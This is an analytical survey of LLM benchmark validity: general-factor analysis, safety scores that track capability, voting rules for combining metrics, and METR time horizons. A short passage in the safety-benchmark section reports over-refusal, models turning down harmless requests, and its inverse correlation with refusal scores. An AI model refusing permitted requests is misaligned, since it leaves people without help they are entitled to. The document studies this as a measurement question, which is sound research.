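A single ability accounts for scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark slightly better than it accounts for scores on two reasoning benchmarks, which supports the result from the rankings. The intervals are narrow partly because they come from resampling questions, so they don't include the variation that a different choice of models could introduce.

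Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42, and Desai and colleagues cite the pair as an example of two concepts that benchmarks do separate. The large gain in the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a statistical model with one ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores to deal with this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but don't mention doing so here. A single trait, general caution, might therefore explain much of the gain.

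Safety benchmarks can be well made and still agree only weakly with each other. Bias may be several different things, and some useful measures combine parts that needn't correlate. The Apgar score, for instance, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs such as pulse and breathing. But if the parts don't correlate, a good result on one is weak evidence about the others, so a paper that tests one kind of bias should name that kind in its claim.

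### Format against concept

Some bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a fairly clean test of whether a benchmark's format affects its scores. If gender bias were a single trait, the gender score from BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, should correlate more strongly with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's race score. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the latter correlation averaged at most 0.28. Models with more gender bias may well have more racial bias too, but that wouldn't explain why two measures of gender bias correlate so weakly.

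Their other test of format is less convincing. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model graded the answers, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. But a language model graded nine of the ten refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so grouping the benchmarks by format almost amounts to separating refusal from the other two concepts. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, but one benchmark is too little evidence to separate the effects of format and concept.

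It is better to change the format and keep the questions. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models 200 text puzzles based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. Each model answered the same puzzles by choosing from eight options and by writing out the missing piece. Three of the models scored as follows:

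| | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last to first when the models had to write their own answers. Its lead over Grok in that format could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but Claude's fall of 17.5 points is too large to be chance. Claude and Grok may have done worse on written answers because the researchers had turned off their extended reasoning for these puzzles. Two papers that each used only one of the formats would reach different conclusions about which model is best at abstract reasoning.

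### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report its accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result released with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

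Researchers compared how strongly accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A fairness test from DecodingTrust also correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). The test compares models' guesses about whether people in different groups earn more than $50,000, so a model that knows more about real inequalities can look less fair. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and it clearly correlated more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks.

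The BBQ result is good evidence that its accuracy score doesn't isolate bias, but weaker evidence that the score measures reasoning in particular. Results on different bias benchmarks agree so little that many accuracy tests would seem to belong in another category. The comparison also doesn't control for what all the capability benchmarks have in common, so BBQ accuracy might just rise with general ability.

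Similar rankings also don't guarantee that two benchmarks need the same ability. Rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, have a correlation of 0.57 with rankings on EntityMatching, which the large evaluation project HELM classifies as a reasoning benchmark. Yet modeling separate abilities for this pair raised the AUROC by 0.063, about five times the average for pairs with the same capability label. Correlations between rankings can flag a suspicious benchmark, but someone then has to read its questions.

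Most of these findings don't depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts grew from 0.21 to 0.38.

### One factor behind many scores

If capability benchmarks all correlate, a single dimension might lie behind them. Factor analysis looks for the smallest number of dimensions that would reproduce the correlations. With one factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark *j* is

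$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

where *g* is the model's position on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading, and *e* is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and the factor accounts for a share λ² of each benchmark's variance.

Haznitrama and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor was enough. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had the highest loading, at 0.943. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, had the lowest, at 0.768. Multiplying these two loadings gives the correlation that the factor implies between the two benchmarks, 0.72. The ten squared loadings average 0.75, so the general factor explains 75% of the variance.

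Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. This comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most and doesn't separate shared variation from noise. When all *K* benchmarks correlate equally, at *r*, the share of the first component is

$$\frac{1 + (K - 1)\,r}{K}$$

With five benchmarks, an average correlation of about 0.875 gives 90%. Five uncorrelated benchmarks would still give 20%. The 75% and the 90% come from different methods and different numbers of benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't show that the second set of models was more uniform.

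*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger number of factors, eight, in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Its tasks were more varied, including summarisation and social judgement, but it also used a more generous rule for counting factors. The rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single average task, and even random numbers would produce many of those in a table of this size. Haznitrama and colleagues and Krakauer used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than random data would produce. The eight factors did reappear when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models, which counts in their favour.

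A general factor can also appear within one area. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance in scores across 83 models and six creative domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Fluid reasoning therefore doesn't explain it, but differences in knowledge or in how well models follow instructions might.

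### General ability, or a wide range of models?

A large factor can come from the choice of models. Suppose researchers test four small models and four large ones on maths and law (the scores are invented):

| | Maths and law scores of the four models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 and 20, 20 and 30, 30 and 20, 30 and 30 | 0 |
| Large | 70 and 70, 70 and 80, 80 and 70, 80 and 80 | 0 |
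| All eight | | 0.96 |

Among models of the same size, skill at maths does not predict skill at law. When models of all sizes are analysed together, one component accounts for 98% of the variance in scores, because the large models beat the small ones at everything.

Researchers can find out how much of the real factor arises this way by predicting each score from a model's size or release date and analysing what is left over. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used size, with results from a public leaderboard of open models. Most model sizes on newer leaderboards are undisclosed, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date for 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Krakauer also used release date.

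| | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Size and date explain part of the general factor, but much of it remains. Some of what remains may still be an effect of size, because developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and adjusting for date does not separate them. The adjustment can also remove too much. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of general ability, and adjusting for it removes some of that ability from the scores.

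Kearns proposes a way to quantify construct validity that separates model size from capability. In this "structured capabilities model", size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, so its main factor tends to become a proxy for size. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, leave out measurement error. Kearns found that the structured model fitted the leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a scaling-law method. This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of size, but it requires the models' sizes, so it can't yet be used on most leading models.

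Shared training is harder to rule out as a reason that benchmark scores correlate. As Krakauer notes, models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. Suppose performance depends on 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses a random 60% of them. Any two tests will share enough skills to correlate about 0.6, and the first principal component of ten such tests will account for 64% of the variance. Correlations alone can't distinguish this from a single ability. Experiments might, for example by training a model on one skill and checking which other scores rise.

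Krakauer argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor and trade off against one another. After removing the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component itself produces negative correlations, because it leaves roughly each score relative to the model's own average, and no model can be above its own average on everything. With five benchmarks that load about equally, the remaining correlations will average close to −0.25 whatever the models are like.

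Krakauer also reports that the general factor explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% for those from April to September 2024. Each figure is based on seven models, and the earlier period is about twice as long, so its models probably differed more in overall strength. The drop may be real, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

The factor is also general only across the benchmarks used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between models' scores on the picture version of their Raven's puzzles and the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. They tested only ten models, though, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

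The general factor is well established as a description of how language models differ, and single-number capability indices depend on it. The claim that one ability causes the pattern has much less support.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If most benchmarks rise with general capability, some safety benchmarks may too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 chat models. It used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as a capabilities score and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. The paper's title refers to the worry that a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and present this as progress on safety.

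Two of their examples are benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. The capabilities score correlated 0.787 with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.621 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. Ren and colleagues compare these with 0.675, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That baseline is too low, because a score that combines 12 benchmarks has less noise than any one of them, so correlations with it tend to be higher. The 70.8% implies that a typical capability benchmark correlates about 0.84 with the combined score. By that standard, MT-Bench is close to being another capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena is clearly further away.

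Desai and colleagues' later results partly support Ren and colleagues, most strongly for ethics benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues paired these with capability benchmarks, separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.012 (0.012 to 0.014), the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. Across ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings were on average only 0.04 closer to those of capability benchmarks than to those of other safety concepts.

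Scores on the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks had a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer couldn't pass off a capability gain as a safety gain on them. One of these benchmarks, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and a model that gets fewer questions right counts as safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A good safety score on WMDP can therefore mean that a model lacks this knowledge or that it refuses to share it.

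Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did not simply follow capability, so the warning about safetywashing applies only to some kinds of safety benchmark. To credit a new training method with a safety gain, a developer should compare models of similar capability, ideally the same model with and without the method.

### Does another benchmark add anything?

Maimon and colleagues suggest several checks for whether a new benchmark is redundant, including whether its scores correlate above 0.90 with those of an existing benchmark and whether existing benchmarks together predict more than 80% of the variance in its scores. By their combined measure, a test of classifying film reviews was largely redundant, while GPQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, added something new.

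These checks show whether a benchmark changes the ranking of the models studied, but not whether it measures the construct. Two tests of reasoning could be redundant because both are excellent or because both have the same flaw. Redundancy can also disappear when the models change. A benchmark that agrees with the others across 60 ordinary models might disagree about a model trained on one of the benchmarks, which is when a second benchmark is most useful.

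Zhu shows that two reasonable tests of redundancy can give different answers. Zhu examined whether economic benchmarks, which cover paid professional work and tool use (GDPval is one example), measure anything beyond general capability. In the factor analysis, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. However, Zhu also hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, summarised as either one factor or three. With linear methods, using three factors instead of one lowered the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores scaled to a variance of 1.

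The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The interval may also be too narrow, because some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings. With linear methods, the extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the advantage isn't specific to economic work. These results don't support a claim that economic usefulness is a separate ability. A company choosing a model for office work still has some reason to look at the economic scores, because one overall index probably leaves out part of what they measure.

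## Combining several metrics into one ranking

A company that has scored several models on several metrics still has to choose one model. The usual way to turn many scores into one ranking is to average them, but an average depends on the scale of each metric. In this invented example, two systems have scores on two metrics:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Plain mean | Metric 2, rescaled | Mean after rescaling |
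|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.90 | **0.80** |

A has the higher plain mean. But suppose all known systems score between 0.2 and 0.4 on metric 2, so a researcher rescales it to turn 0.2 into 0 and 0.4 into 1. B's lead of 0.08 on that metric becomes 0.40, and B wins easily. Rescaling gave metric 2 five times as much weight. Keeping the original scale would also have been a decision about weight, because a metric on which systems score close together has little influence on a plain mean.

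Rescaling often uses the range of scores among the systems being compared. Here B wins if that range is narrower than 0.8, and A wins if it is wider. Adding one very bad system and one very good one could therefore reverse the order of A and B without changing either one's scores.

A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, avoids part of the problem because multiplying all the scores on one metric by 100 doesn't change the order, though adding a constant to them still can. B has the higher geometric mean, 0.52 to 0.49, because its lead on metric 2 is larger in proportion (27%) than A's lead on metric 1 (14%).

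*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions two assumptions behind averaging metrics. One is that a point on any metric is worth the same as a point on any other, which is hard to defend when one metric is accuracy and another is speed. The other is that a very good score on one metric can make up for a very bad score on another. If a team knows how serious each kind of error is, it can weight the metrics accordingly. Otherwise the weights are a judgement about what matters, and readers can assess that judgement only if the team states it.

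### Letting the metrics vote

Ranks have no scale, so researchers can treat each metric as a voter and each system as a candidate. The simplest rule is that one system beats another if more metrics rank it higher. With three metrics and three systems, this can already fail:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | A | B | C |
| Metric 2 | B | C | A |
| Metric 3 | C | A | B |

System A beats system B on metrics 1 and 3, B beats system C on metrics 1 and 2, and C beats A on metrics 2 and 3. Whichever system a researcher ranks first, another system beats it on two of the three metrics.

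Such cycles occur in real results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one among older models on the formal logic questions of MMLU, using results from the HELM evaluation project:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter and faster answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Gordienko and colleagues searched all 57 MMLU subjects for such cycles and found them in 51. Voting also ignores the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, even though its accuracy is 25 points lower.

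The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule solves the problem completely. With at least three systems and two metrics, no rule for turning rankings into one ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every metric ranks X above Y, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two systems.
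- No single metric decides every comparison whatever the others show.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can combine every possible set of rankings perfectly, but a rule may still work well on the rankings that a particular set of metrics produces. The theorem also applies only to rules that use ranks alone. It does not cover a plain mean of scores, which assumes that the metrics' scales are comparable.

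The last condition also matters less for metrics than for people. An election that always follows one voter is unfair to the others, but a metric can't be treated unfairly. A team that names accuracy as its primary metric makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense, often for good reason.

### The Borda count and the Kemeny rule

Suppose three metrics rank three systems in the order A, B, C, and two other metrics rank them in the order B, C, A. The Borda count gives a system two points for each first place, one for each second and none for third. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

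The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the metrics. It counts disagreements in pairs, as Kendall's tau does:

| Possible ranking | Disagreements with the three A B C metrics | Disagreements with the two B C A metrics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | **4** |
| B A C | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 |
| B C A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |

The other three orderings have totals of 9 or more because they put C above B, which no metric does. A therefore wins under the Kemeny rule. Most of the metrics rank A above each rival, but coming last on two of them lowers A's Borda count.

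The Borda result depends on C, which violates Arrow's fourth condition. Without C, A would beat B by 3 points to 2. Adding C makes B the winner, even though C is worse than B on every metric. Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged ranks for accuracy, time and length on high-school world history. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Many leaderboards have the same weakness because they rank models by mean win rate, which gives the same order as the Borda count.

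The Kemeny rule can also violate the fourth condition when there are cycles. It is slow to compute because even ten systems have about 3.6 million possible orderings, and Rofin and colleagues left it out for this reason. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used it to rank models that extract information from medical reports, with metrics and use cases as the voters. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where language models rank one another's answers, the Kemeny rule came closer to human rankings than the other voting rules, including the Borda count. This is stronger evidence for using the rule with judges who are all trying to assess the same thing than with metrics like accuracy and speed, which would disagree even if both were measured perfectly.

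When Rofin and colleagues used other rules to re-rank the 30 entries on GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks, the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places, though the mean and the Borda count agreed on which seven systems were best. For SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, they report a Kendall's tau of only 0.24 between the mean and the Borda count. This figure must be wrong, because they also report that the two rankings of 22 systems had the same top five and the same bottom seven, which makes a tau below 0.34 impossible.

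### Rankings that can't form a cycle

Gordienko and colleagues ask when voting by metrics does work. One answer is that it works when the rankings are single-peaked, meaning the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs from small models to large ones, a small model might rank first on speed, a large one on accuracy, and a mid-sized one on a third metric.

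This prevents cycles because, among any three models on the line, no metric ranks the middle one last. If a metric's top-ranked model is to the left of the middle one, the metric ranks the right-hand model lower still, and the reverse holds if its top-ranked model is to the right. But a cycle requires each of the three models to come last on at least one metric. In a cycle, one majority of the metrics ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. The first two majorities must share at least one metric, and that metric ranks C last. By the same argument, the other two pairs of majorities share metrics that rank A last and B last.

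On the MMLU questions about human aging, for example, three metrics each rank a different model first, but none ranks the June 2023 version of GPT-4 last. That model scores better than each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 settings in all. The rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%). Many of these were easy cases, however, because four of the six metrics were versions of exact match that differed only in how much extra text or formatting they allowed. Rankings were single-peaked for every subject in 411 of the 415 settings that used only those four metrics, but in just 1,015 of the other 3,071, which included at least one efficiency metric.

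Most of the model sets were also small, which makes the condition easier to meet. With three models and three metrics, even random rankings are single-peaked 78% of the time. The hardest test combined one accuracy metric with time and length. For single subjects, those rankings were single-peaked in only 40% of cases, though majority voting still gave a ranking without cycles in 81%.

A ranking without cycles can still give too much weight to one quality. If a benchmark has four versions of exact match and one measure of speed, speed cannot change the result of any comparison on which the other four agree. Voting removes the effect of the metrics' different scales, but the choice of metrics determines how much weight each quality gets.

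### Varied tasks and stable rankings

The same problems arise when the voters are tasks and a benchmark combines their results into one score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how far a benchmark's ranking can move when nothing relevant has changed. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some answer labels in a task with random ones. Randomising half the labels should halve every gap between models on that task without changing their order. The task then has half as much weight in the average.

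Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of noise that changed the final ranking most, then compared the size of that change with how much the tasks disagreed. The correlation was 0.96, although two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, probably raised it. In the worst case, 54% of model pairs switched order on OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six varied tasks, compared with 11% on GLUE, whose tasks resemble one another.

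Much of this trade-off is a matter of logic. If all tasks give the same ranking, no set of weights can change it, and the more they disagree, the more the weights matter. The worst cases were extreme, because the search could randomise 99% of a task's labels, which almost deletes the task. A milder version kept at least half of each task's labels intact, so a task's weight could fall by no more than about half. This test is more informative, because few benchmark designers could defend their weights to within a factor of two. Even then, 13% of the OpenLLM pairs reversed, and one of the 100 models moved by about 45 places.

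Zhang and Hardt tested eleven leaderboards based on win rates by adding weaker models instead of noise. On more than half of them, the right choice of weaker models could change a leading model's rank by at least half the number of leading models.

### Choosing a few metrics to represent many

Large evaluations are expensive, so organisers often publish a "lite" version with fewer tests. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two definitions of a representative subset of metrics, where a metric is anything that ranks the systems, including a score on a single dataset.

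Their first definition, positional representation, protects models from losing their good results when only some metrics are kept. Suppose the full set has 100 metrics and the organisers choose a group size of 10. A model that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two of the chosen ones, and a model in the top two on 76 metrics must be in the top two on at least seven. The same rule applies to every model and every position. A simple algorithm finds such a subset by repeatedly adding the metric that counts toward the most unmet requirements.

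Positional representation sets no upper limit, so a model could look better on the subset than on the full set. Positional proportionality prevents this by requiring, for every model *a* and every position *r*,

$$\left|\frac{\text{metrics in the full set with } a \text{ in the top } r}{\text{size of the full set}} - \frac{\text{chosen metrics with } a \text{ in the top } r}{\text{size of the subset}}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

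With ε at 0.04, a model that comes first on 20% of all metrics must come first on 16% to 24% of the chosen ones. Each model's average Borda score, on a scale from 0 to 1, will also be within ε of its score on the full set. Two models whose full-set scores differ by less than 2ε can still swap places.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that a subset of at most ln(2*m*)/ε² metrics is enough for *m* models, however many metrics the full set has. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 120 models and an ε of 0.2, the limit is 137 metrics, barely below the 141 in the part of BIG-Bench they studied. They got much better results by searching for the best subset by computer. For BIG-Bench, HELM and a set of 50 patient-safety measures for Californian hospitals, they found subsets that were smaller than the official ones and more representative by both definitions. The official subsets were not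 designed to meet these definitions, so this doesn't show that they are worse for other purposes.

A representative subset has the same faults as the full set. If 80 of 100 metrics are multiple-choice tests, most of the subset will be too. Procaccia and colleagues also warn that a subset chosen for today's models may not represent the full set for new ones, and they recommend recomputing the subset occasionally.

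Some benchmarks are easier to shorten than others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) ranked AI systems on a few tasks from each benchmark and compared that ranking with the one from all the benchmark's tasks. Spearman's rho between the two rankings ranged from 0.75 for CyberGym to 0.99 for WideSearch. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the tasks after seeing the full results.

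### Reporting without a single ranking

Researchers can also report each metric separately. The best-known early example for language models is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which in 2022 tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and reported accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency side by side. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and metric. More accurate models were usually also more robust and fair, but reporting the metrics separately revealed exceptions. On questions about stories, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced changes such as typing errors.

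Readers of such a table still have to decide for themselves how much each column matters. HELM's leaderboards also ranked models by mean win rate. When Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, announced the results of a later leaderboard for Arabic, it began with the model that had the highest mean score.

A compromise is to remove only the systems that nobody could have a reason to prefer. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Removing the dominated systems leaves the Pareto set, which can be found without weighting the metrics or putting them on a common scale.

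*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that required calls to data tools, and scored each model on nine metrics. In the published results, Claude Opus 4.6 dominates eight of the other twelve models, including the one ranked second overall. The Pareto set, meaning the models that no other model dominates, contains Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the three models at the bottom of the overall ranking.

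The bottom three models are in the Pareto set because of two efficiency metrics, which reward taking few steps and not repeating a tool call. Qwen-3.5-9B makes so few tool calls that it gets perfect scores on both, though it has the worst score on each of the other seven metrics. Llama-3.3-70B beats GPT-5.4 only on avoiding repetition, by 0.998 to 0.994, but that is enough to keep it in the set. Without the two efficiency metrics, only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 remain. A Pareto set is therefore most useful when there are few metrics and researchers ignore differences too small to matter.

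A more direct way to handle such cases is to set minimum scores on some metrics and rank on another, as Ng recommends for product teams. If a bank ranks models by fewest steps, Qwen-3.5-9B comes first. If it also requires a score of at least 0.70 for choosing the right tools, GPT-5.4 comes first. With a minimum of 0.85, only Claude Opus 4.6 qualifies.

Gordienko and colleagues use voting to shortlist models. If the metrics' votes form a cycle, they look for a model that still beats every other one. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from that group by the metric that matters most. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, voting gave a full ranking on 40, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the other 19.

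Dominance also gives a partial order, in which some pairs of systems are unranked. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, used partial orders to compare three algorithms for training neural networks by their final performance and their speed. If one algorithm performed better and another was faster, they left the two unranked. They built one partial order for each of eight test problems and measured how typical each order was. The least typical came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the most basic algorithm beat two improved versions of itself, an exception that an average would have hidden.

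A single ranking built from people's votes can also serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which 40% of users dislike all of the top three. Those users would be better off if the top three included a model they like, even if most other users don't like it.

### What a stable ranking proves

Researchers who publish one ranking can check how much it depends on their choices. FinTrace's overall score is the unweighted mean of its nine metrics, and Cao and colleagues recomputed it nine times, leaving out a different metric each time. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was never below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models swapped places. The top three models stayed the same each time. Using the median instead of the mean, or giving groups of metrics equal weight, also swapped only one pair.

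The ranking also stays the same when the grades are rescaled. Six of the nine metrics are grades from 1 to 5, which Cao and colleagues divide by 5, so the worst possible grade counts as 0.2. Rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1 changes the scores, lowering Qwen-3.5-9B's from 0.41 to 0.29, for example, but leaves all 13 models in the same order.

These checks show that the ranking does not depend on any one metric or on the exact weights, but not that it puts the most useful model first. One of the nine metrics measures whether the final answer is factually correct, which many users would care about most. On that metric, GPT-5.4 comes first, with 3.00 against 2.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, and OSS-120B comes sixth, compared with eleventh overall. Tau between the correctness ranking and the overall ranking is only about 0.67.

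Leaving out one metric at a time has little effect when several metrics overlap. If a benchmark had nine copies of the same flawed metric, removing any one would leave tau at 1. In FinTrace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned all six sets of grades, so a bias in its judgement would remain whichever metric the researchers dropped. Cao and colleagues tested for this by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade everything, and only two pairs swapped ranks. But two judges can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A strong general factor also makes rankings stable, because nearly any mixture of metrics will then put the same models first.

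People's judgements are better evidence of validity. Six annotators scored 90 of the models' attempts on three of the metrics, without knowing which model they were grading. Their average grades put three models in the same order as the overall ranking. This was an easy test because those models were spaced apart in the ranking, at third, sixth and ninth, and it did not show whether averaging all nine metrics identifies the best model. To test that, researchers could ask financial analysts to use the leading models in their work and record how often they have to correct the answers.

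## Single-number measures of general AI capability

FinTrace's ranking covers financial questions, but other single numbers are used to support much broader claims about how capable AI is overall and how quickly it is improving. Two of the best known are the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

### Measuring ability in hours

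METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version that METR updated until May 2026, which uses 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR typically had about four professionals attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on a value supplied by an expert.

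Each AI model tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β says how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. In this invented example, two models have the same horizon of four hours but different slopes:

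| Human time for the task | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 8% |

Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 2^(−1.386/β), which is about 48 minutes for the model with the shallow slope and 108 minutes for the steep one. The steep model is therefore better for someone who wants dependable help with one-hour jobs. The shallow model is better for 16-hour jobs if a person can check the results and discard the failures. The 50% horizon doesn't reflect this difference because it is the same for both models.

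The slope can also distort the 50% horizon. In March 2026 METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the model's record had improved, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallower. The shallower curve then predicts higher success rates on the longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain the fit.

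METR found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared slope, though, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons must rank the models identically, and a paper that reported both would be reporting one measurement.

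### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A January 2026 METR note by one of the measure's main developers corrects several common misreadings. A four-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the work that a model's success replaces, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A four-hour horizon also does not mean that people can hand over every job shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

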